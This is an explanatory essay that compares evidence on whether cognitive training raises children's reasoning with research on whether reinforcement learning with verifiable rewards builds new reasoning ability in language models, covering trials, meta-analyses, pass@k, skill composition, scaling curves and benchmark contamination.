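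Ten points from 16 hours of games would be about three times the average gain from a year of school. The study had only 28 children and one reasoning test, so the true gain could easily be much smaller. But the opposite results in the two groups are evidence against a general boost from attention or motivation, which should have raised both scores in both groups.

Some later programmes had effects that lasted for months. In *Supporting preschoolers’ cognitive development*, which followed about 100 preschoolers, both trained groups still scored higher than the control group on fluid reasoning a year later, but their language skills barely benefited. *Changing priorities in the development of cognitive competence and school learning* describes a course that taught ten-year-olds to find and compare the relations behind number series and mathematical analogies. Their mathematical reasoning was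 still better six months later, and they also improved at non-mathematical analogies. The improvement extended beyond the types of problem they had practised, but solving any analogy mainly requires finding relations, which the course had taught.

### Spatial training

Spatial training has children rotate shapes, remember positions or complete patterns, often in the hope of improving their maths. Nicholas Judd and Torkel Klingberg tested it on more than 17,000 Swedish children aged six to eight in *Training Spatial Cognition Enhances Mathematical Learning* (2021). The children used an app for 20 or 33 minutes a day over seven weeks, which comes to about 12 or 19 hours if they trained every school day.

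All the children spent about half that time placing numbers on a line, an exercise that later included sums. After the first week, which was the same for everyone, the researchers randomly assigned each child to one of five plans for the other half. The plans contained different proportions of rotation puzzles, visual working-memory tasks and non-verbal reasoning tasks. In the reasoning tasks, the child completed a sequence of spatial patterns.

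Every group improved at maths, according to Karolinska Institutet's *These cognitive exercises help children boost their math skills, study shows* (2021). Reasoning practice helped most, followed by working memory practice, and both helped significantly more than rotation practice. Klingberg said in PsyPost's *A massive psychology study has found that spatial cognition training can enhance children's math learning* (2022) that the three maths tests were not part of the training.

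Because the groups were so large and differed only in their plans, this is strong evidence that some cognitive exercises help young children's maths more than others. However, the study had no untrained group, so the total benefit of each plan is unknown. It also had no group that spent all its time on maths, which might have done better still. There was no long-term follow-up, and Klingberg holds an unpaid post at the foundation that owns the app.

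Across 29 smaller controlled studies with 3,765 participants, spatial training raised maths scores by an average of 0.28 standard deviations and spatial scores by 0.49. Individual results have been inconsistent. In the first published experiment, six- to eight-year-olds who practised mental rotation for 40 minutes became better at problems such as 4 + __ = 7. *Spatial Visualization Supports Students’ Math* reports that children in a later study, who had three sessions a week for six weeks, became better at rotating shapes but not at maths or other spatial tasks.

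### Far transfer across many programmes

Sala and colleagues combined meta-analyses to find out whether any programme or age group stood out. Their data covered 332 samples with 21,968 people, across working-memory training, music, chess, video games and games that involve physical exercise. Working-memory training improved other memory tasks, by an amount that varied with the population. Far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the trained ones, was small at most, and it disappeared when the researchers used only trials with active controls and corrected for publication bias. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the figures for each group in standard deviations.

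| Programme for children | Far transfer, all trials | Far transfer, active controls only and corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typical development | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Music | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The corrected chess figure is based on only three samples, while the two working memory figures are based on 15 and 12. In the uncorrected results, the averages for different programmes and populations varied slightly less than chance alone would predict, so there is no sign that some types of training work and others don't.

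*Training Willpower* reports less uniform results. Of the 16 meta-analyses it reviews, ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. But some of them counted improvement on a different test of self-control as far transfer, which is a much weaker standard than improvement in reasoning or schoolwork.

Training in working memory, music or chess now seems very unlikely to bring a large general benefit. Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer does not exist, but that goes further than the evidence, because their analysis did not cover programmes that teach reasoning, such as Klauer's, or the spatial exercises in the Swedish app.

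The strongest reply comes from the trial in Mainz, where gains in reasoning and geometry became significant only six months after the training. Berger and colleagues point out that most trials stop measuring after a few months at most. If better working memory helps children learn more from later lessons, those trials would miss most of the benefit. Berger's team also suggests that training whole classes may help, because classmates who improve together can affect one another.

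Other trials of similar training give reasons for caution. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, combined 50 studies of the program used in Mainz and found effects consistently near zero on untrained cognitive abilities. Rode, Robson and colleagues (2014), in *Is Working Memory Training Effective?*, compared 156 third-graders who trained in school with 126 who had ordinary lessons, and found only very small and inconsistent gains. Neither result rules out a delayed benefit, since Rode's team tested the children soon after training.

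In an Australian trial, Gehan Roberts and colleagues gave Cogmed working memory training to half of 452 first-graders with low working memory, and followed both groups for two years. *Academic Outcomes 2 Years After Working Memory Training for Children With Low Working Memory* (2016) reports that the trained children did better on one type of visuospatial memory for a year, but lost the advantage by the second year. Training never improved their reading or spelling, and after two years their maths scores were slightly worse than the untrained children's.

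The two trials used the same program with children of nearly the same age, so their disagreement matters. The Australian children's weaker starting memories probably don't explain it, since the benefit in Mainz did not differ systematically for children who started low. More plausible explanations are chance and the Australian team's decision to train individual children rather than whole classes, which would have removed any benefit from classmates improving together. A second trial that randomised whole classes and followed them for three years would help settle the question. Until then, the Mainz results are better treated as a promising exception than as a typical effect.

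### Whether gains last

Early programmes often raise children's IQ scores for a while. John Protzko's *The Environment in Raising Early Intelligence* (2015), a meta-analysis of 39 randomised trials with 7,584 children, found that the gains faded after the programmes ended. This happened mainly because the treated children lost their advantage, not because the control children caught up.

IQ is a rank among children of the same age, so a child can lose an advantage without forgetting anything. A four-year-old who solves harder puzzles than her peers after a programme may still solve them at seven, but by then most of her classmates can too. Her score falls because she has developed more slowly than average since the programme ended.

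Fade-out is hard to reconcile with the idea that a higher IQ leads to faster learning, which then raises IQ further. If that were the main process, early gains should grow. Gains may fade because children's abilities adjust to the demands of their surroundings, so the benefit shrinks when a stimulating programme stops. Another possible explanation is that some programmes teach skills that are useful on tests for young children but less useful on the harder tests given later.

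Pupils at Perry Preschool, a programme for poor children in Michigan in the 1960s, had a clear IQ advantage at about age five, but it disappeared in the early school years. As adults, however, they earned more and committed fewer crimes than the control group. Berger and colleagues list Perry and a programme for undernourished infants in Jamaica among those that improved executive functions, such as self-control, in the very long run. Gains across the listed programmes ranged from 0.25 to well over 0.5 standard deviations.

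In at least one case, part of the IQ gain itself lasted. The Abecedarian Project in North Carolina gave poor children full-time educational care from infancy to age five, and at 21 they still scored about 4 points higher than the control group. All three programmes were far more intensive than a few weeks of computer exercises, and they served disadvantaged children, who may have had more to gain. Their results don't show that a short course would have a lasting effect on children in ordinary circumstances.

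### Whether younger brains gain more

Plasticity is the brain's capacity to change with experience. A sensitive period is a stage at which a particular kind of experience has an unusually strong or lasting effect. Different abilities can have different sensitive periods, so evidence about vision or language doesn't show when reasoning is easiest to train.

Studies of severe neglect provide the clearest evidence that timing can affect general ability. In *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (2007), Charles Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned some young children in Romanian institutions to foster care. The fostered children later had higher IQ scores than those who stayed, and the gain was larger for children placed at a younger age. But removing severe deprivation early is very different from giving extra practice to a child who already has a normal home and school.

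*A Window of Opportunity for Cognitive Training in Adolescence* (Knoll, Fuhrmann and colleagues, 2016) tested whether training works better at some ages than others by giving the same programmes to 663 people aged 11 to 33. Participants were randomly assigned to practise solving matrix puzzles, judging which colour of dot was more numerous, or telling faces apart. Each person could do up to 20 online sessions of up to 12 minutes, or at most four hours in total.

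All age groups improved at matrix puzzles, but people aged about 16 to 33 improved more than those aged 11 to 15. The gains remained three to nine months later, although about a third of those who had practised the puzzles missed the final test. The practice did not improve working memory in any age group.

The adults had volunteered individually and received more money than the adolescents, which might have made them try harder. But leaving the adults out did not change the pattern, so pay can't explain the difference between younger and older adolescents. Knoll and colleagues suggest that older participants may have found better strategies, or that the brain regions involved in reasoning are still very adaptable in late adolescence. *The relationship between pubertal hormones and brain plasticity* reports that frontal and parietal activity during such tasks doesn't resemble that of adults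 until late adolescence.

These results contradict the belief that earlier training always works better, but nobody in the study was under 11. They also show that a few hours of practice can raise scores on the kind of puzzle that schools use in entrance exams, but they show no sign of a wider benefit.

Evidence from younger children suggests the opposite. *Executive attention training effects in children aged 4 and 6 years* compared training with active and passive control groups of 30 children each. On Raven's matrices, the trained four-year-olds gained 4.3 puzzles more than their active control group, and the trained six-year-olds gained 2.1 more than theirs, or about 1.2 and 0.5 standard deviations of the pre-training scores. On the trained task, however, the six-year-olds improved more. Larger studies rarely find any far transfer, so an effect of 1.2 standard deviations is implausibly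 large, and the age difference needs replication with more children and more than one reasoning test.

For spatial skills, *First demonstration of effective spatial training for near transfer to spatial performance* cites a meta-analysis of 217 studies with an average gain of 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.61 for children under 13. But the studies used different exercises and tests, so age may not explain the difference. The best age for training may also depend on the skill.

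Brain scans show that reasoning practice can change the brain well after childhood. In *Experience-Dependent Plasticity in White Matter Microstructure* (2012), Mackey and colleagues scanned 23 young adults before and after a three-month course for the American law school entrance test, which relies heavily on reasoning. The wiring of their frontal and parietal regions changed in ways not seen in 22 similar people who had not yet taken the course. Participants chose whether to enrol, so differences in motivation or other study could have contributed.

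There is less imaging evidence on children. *Resting State EEG Related to Mathematical Improvement After Spatial Training in Children* (Zhang, Zaphf and Klingberg, 2021) recorded electrical brain activity in 57 children aged six and seven before and after 25 days of practice. All of them did number-line exercises, along with either mental rotation or working-memory tasks. Resting brain activity changed similarly in both groups, and both improved more at maths than 50 children who had only their usual lessons. The shared number-line practice could account for much of this. A change in the brain also doesn't establish far transfer, because learning even a narrow skill must change the brain.

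## Whether training raises reasoning ability in AI models

Language models get better at maths problems when trained on them, much as children get better at the puzzles they practise. In both cases, it is unclear whether practice improves reasoning or only performance on similar problems. Models are easier to study than children in one way, because a researcher can copy a model, train one copy and compare the two on as many tests as needed.

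### How a model learns from checked answers

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but often doesn't answer questions in a usable form. Some developers add mid-training, which is more text prediction on selected material such as worked solutions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers from people or from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it according to the results.

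Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code with tests. According to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the dominant method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16, with some randomness so that they differ.
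2. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to make the tokens in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable.

If two answers out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO then divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

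If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, each one's reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so very hard problems are almost useless for training. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 will contain a correct answer. The reward also usually depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as much as sound reasoning.

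### The case that training only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with the base models they were trained from, in maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

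For example, suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems. It scores 5 per cent with one attempt and about 99 per cent with 100, by the formula for repeated attempts. After training, it has a 90 per cent chance on seven of the problems but can no longer solve the other three. It now scores 63 per cent with one attempt and 70 per cent with 100. The base model scores higher from 24 attempts onwards, but the trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer.

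Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and adds no fundamentally new reasoning. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's written reasoning, but that comparison used only two problems, so it is weak evidence that all of a trained model's reasoning was present from the start.

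Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. However, Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that surpassing the stronger model requires large-scale RLVR.

### Lucky guesses, longer training and combined skills

With many attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. If each guess has a 1 per cent chance of being right, 256 guesses have a 92 per cent chance of including the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a version of pass@k that accounts for whether the reasoning is correct, and argues that RLVR encourages correct reasoning.

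Lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole pattern. For the hardest GSM8K school maths problems that the models had solved, Yue's team read the reasoning behind the correct answers. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but programming showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

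Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reported that training for roughly 2,000 steps increased the range of problems a model could solve. The gains tended to be largest where the base model had done badly.

RLVR may also teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues first taught a model to apply two functions separately. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one to the result of the other, and the model could use this ability in new settings.

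*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found something similar with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 38 from 3, 5 and 7 by multiplying 5 by 7 and adding 3. After training, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in their training data, and puzzles whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. They still had trouble with some deeply nested calculations.

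*OMEGA* (2025) found much less improvement. Training models on separate maths skills improved each skill and raised accuracy on one type of pattern-matching problem from 6 to 22 per cent. But it did not improve accuracy on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the distinction between sharpening and new ability can also break down on long problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, it will succeed about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, it will succeed about once in eight. None of the steps is new, but the model can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

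### Problems that a model gains and loses

A model can learn to solve some new problems while its pass@k falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) help explain why in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They point out that a model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem on each attempt is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it keeps making the model's most likely solutions more likely and rarer ones less likely.

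Chen's team trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on the same problems 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth pass, its average score on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent with one attempt per problem, and fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent with 256. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number became unsolvable. A model can therefore gain the ability to solve some problems even when the total it can solve falls.

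Chance accounts for some of this movement. A model with a constant 0.3 per cent chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts 46 per cent of the time, so the problem could appear to become solvable without any change in the model. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Wrong answers get a reward of −1 in their set-up, so a group of failures presumably still changes the model by making those failures less likely.

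Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training produced both gains and losses in the same model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 maths problems. On AIME 2024, its score rose when it had one attempt per problem but fell when it had 1,024. On BoxNet, a task that the base model very rarely solved, the score rose in both cases, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024.

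They also compared the strategies each model used when it answered each of 240 questions 16 times. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's answers to the same question. On one programming question, for example, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

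This doesn't establish that training produced any new strategies. If the base model uses a strategy 5 per cent of the time, there is a 44 per cent chance that none of 16 answers will use it. Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can widen or narrow the range of solved problems just by changing how often a model uses each strategy in a fixed set.

The changes are easier to see in chess, where researchers can measure the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games, then on written-out analysis, and finally on puzzles with reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, the final stage mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three,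 but it also more often strengthened a wrong move.

After training, the chess models considered more alternatives and chose better among them, but they didn't look further ahead and still had trouble finding lines longer than five moves. At least in these models, reinforcement learning improved the heuristics that guide search more than the depth of the search.

### How much the base model needs to know

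Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that we can judge whether RLVR creates new abilities only after asking whether the base model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately.

Qu tested this on small models with two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying both in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each problem required two to four operations. The models had different amounts of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were as follows.

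| Supervised training | One attempt, before and after RLVR | 64 attempts, before and after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

The model in the second row could do each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly in testing, so RLVR had no successes to reward. A hundred examples of the two combined were enough for learning to start. In the last row, most of the gain was in single-attempt accuracy, which fits sharpening.

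Another model, Gemma-3-1B, also scored zero after learning the operations separately, but it reached 48 per cent after RLVR. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. RLVR can therefore build on a success rate too low to appear on a test. These were toy problems and very small models, and Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether measuring the separate skills predicts anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't.

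Earlier training also matters in experiments with other tasks. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8 per cent better on hard, unfamiliar tasks than reinforcement learning alone with the same compute. How a model explores during RLVR can also matter. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports higher pass@k when attempts branch from shared beginnings and the sampling adapts to each problem's difficulty.

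These results suggest that the effect of RLVR depends on what the base model can already do. If the model solves a problem fairly often, RLVR mostly makes its correct solutions more likely. RLVR can extend what the model can solve if successes are rare but do occur, or if the model has the necessary skills and sometimes combines them. If the model never succeeds, standard RLVR has nothing to reward, and the model needs examples, easier problems or a better way to explore.

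### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time to find out how performance grows with training. They fitted this curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the pass rate starts at 30 per cent, the ceiling is 61 per cent and B is 1. The model reaches 45.5 per cent at C_mid, 50.7 per cent with twice that compute and 58.2 per cent with ten times as much.

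The ceiling depends on the method. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, while many other changes affected only how quickly the model approached it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of training closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. However, Khatri's team measured progress mainly on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, where they also varied model size and the amount of data.

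Cheng and colleagues tested such predictions on other tasks. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and compared them with results up to step 350, which took almost twice the compute. The predictions were good for maths and for average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning. A curve with no ceiling, on which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fitted the early data about as well as Khatri's curve. One of the two runs kept following the curve with no ceiling, while the other levelled off. Early results can therefore predict scores at the next doubling of compute fairly well without showing where the ceiling is.

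Pre-training affects both how well a model performs after reinforcement learning and how fast it improves. In the chess experiments, models with lower pre-training loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the compute used. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths.

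They estimated that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rises from about 20 per cent for a chess model with 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one with 680 million. These figures are for performance with one attempt. With 16 attempts, extra pre-training often helped more than extra reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. The chess percentages may not apply to models like these.

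Some of the gain comes from longer answers. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), developers raised the limit on a model's answers from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens partway through training. Within 500 steps, the average answer grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55 to 62 per cent. Both then levelled off. The trained model used more inference compute per problem, so not all of the improvement can be counted as better reasoning per token.

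### Does maths or code improve other tasks?

Training on maths sometimes improves performance in other fields. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that some models with better maths skills also did better on other tasks, while others did worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning generally kept or extended their other abilities better than models trained to imitate solutions.

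Later experiments by Cheng and colleagues show how unpredictably training in one subject affects performance in others. They trained Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 on the same maths problems, and both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't improve everything else.

Their explanation is that training changes which strategies a model prefers, and that these preferences carry over to tasks the model represents similarly. A habit of checking each case, for example, might help with a logic puzzle but hurt on a question that calls for a quick estimate. Imitation can cause more harm because it reinforces only the strategies in the examples. The examples in this study came from a larger Qwen model, which may be why imitating them made Gemma worse at every kind of task outside maths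 but made Qwen better at some.

This is better evidence of far transfer than most children's programmes have produced, but it doesn't suggest a reliable general benefit. If maths training had improved reasoning in general, both models should have done better on most tasks that need reasoning.

### Contamination and test format

Contamination means a model has trained on the test questions or close copies of them. It can happen during pre-training, when the questions and answers appear in the training text, or during RLVR, when the model practises the questions. Many developers release only the finished model, so outsiders can't compare it with the base model or search the training problems.

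*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's answers to a question become more alike if it practised that question during RLVR, while its answers to unseen questions stay more varied. Outsiders may be able to use this difference to detect which questions a model was trained on. The paper also raises the concern that some gains reflect over-specialisation rather than robust reasoning.

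A model can also score higher by learning the answer format a test requires, without reasoning any better. Yue's team gave the base models no worked examples, and the models' answers were often badly formatted or nonsensical. If the checker couldn't read half of a base model's correct answers, training that fixed only the format would double its score on a single attempt. Bad formatting would matter much less with hundreds of attempts, because some correct answers would be readable anyway. Formatting could explain part of the gain on one attempt and part of why the base models catch up when given more.

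New questions reduce the risk of contamination, but a model can still benefit from having practised the format. A better test of reasoning would use new problems in several unfamiliar formats and give the base model a few examples of each format first.

### A general factor across models

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and people's scores on mental tests show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. An earlier analysis of 591 models, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), put the share at about 66 per cent.

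The result depends on which models and tests researchers include. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a share of 90 per cent, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work that found separate factors for reasoning and for language modelling.

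A general factor across models also doesn't mean that training one model raises a general ability. Models differ enormously in size and training compute, and increasing either tends to improve almost every score. In the analysis of 591 models, those with more parameters scored higher on the factor, with diminishing returns, but the analysis leaves open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. A model trained on more text might do better on every test because its training data included more of what each test contains.

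To find out whether RLVR raises a general factor, researchers would have to test the same models on many benchmarks before and after training. If RLVR does raise the factor, scores should rise most on the benchmarks that reflect it most strongly, as in the model of schooling in which education acts only on g. Cheng and colleagues found that maths scores improved while some others fell, which looks more like separate effects on particular skills. But they didn't fit a factor model, so this is only suggestive.

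### Learning within a conversation

A model can also learn without changing its parameters. If a prompt contains a few examples of an unfamiliar task, the model can often work out the rule and apply it to a new case. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only while the examples, or notes about them, remain in the model's input. RLVR changes the parameters, so what the model learns is available in every later conversation and to every copy.

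GPT-6 Astra learned in context when it worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3, so its score depended heavily on what the harness preserved. Such tests measure fluid intelligence more closely than maths benchmarks do, because the model can't rely on past practice at the game. However, the ability to learn in context is stored in the parameters, so training could improve it.

Combining skills in context is difficult even when a model has each skill. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found it crucial for a model to recognise a task as a combination and match each skill to the right step. The ability to combine skills matters because there are too many combinations to train on individually, with 10 billion possible sequences for just 100 basic skills and five steps.

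### Applying the tests used for children

In models, as in children, the evidence for near transfer is stronger than the evidence for far transfer. But it is harder to say which tasks are far from a model's training than which are far from a child's. A child who practises number puzzles has probably never studied chemistry, whereas a language model has usually been trained on a great deal of text about both. If a model improves at chemistry after maths training, it might be reasoning better, or it might have become better at using chemistry it had already learned.

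A child's IQ advantage can fade as other children develop, but a model's gains don't fade with time, because its parameters stay the same until someone changes them. Further training can still erase those gains. Gemma, for example, lost ability after being trained to imitate maths solutions. A comparable test of persistence for a model would be whether a gain in reasoning survives later training on something else.

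Pass@k has no close equivalent in research on children. A child who tried the same problem 256 times would remember earlier attempts and learn from them, whereas a model can start each attempt with no memory of the others.

Researchers can control an experiment on a model far better than a school trial, because the trained and untrained copies start out identical. But testing one model on thousands of questions still shows only how that model responds to training. Qwen and Gemma responded differently to the same training, and two base models are too few to show what is typical.
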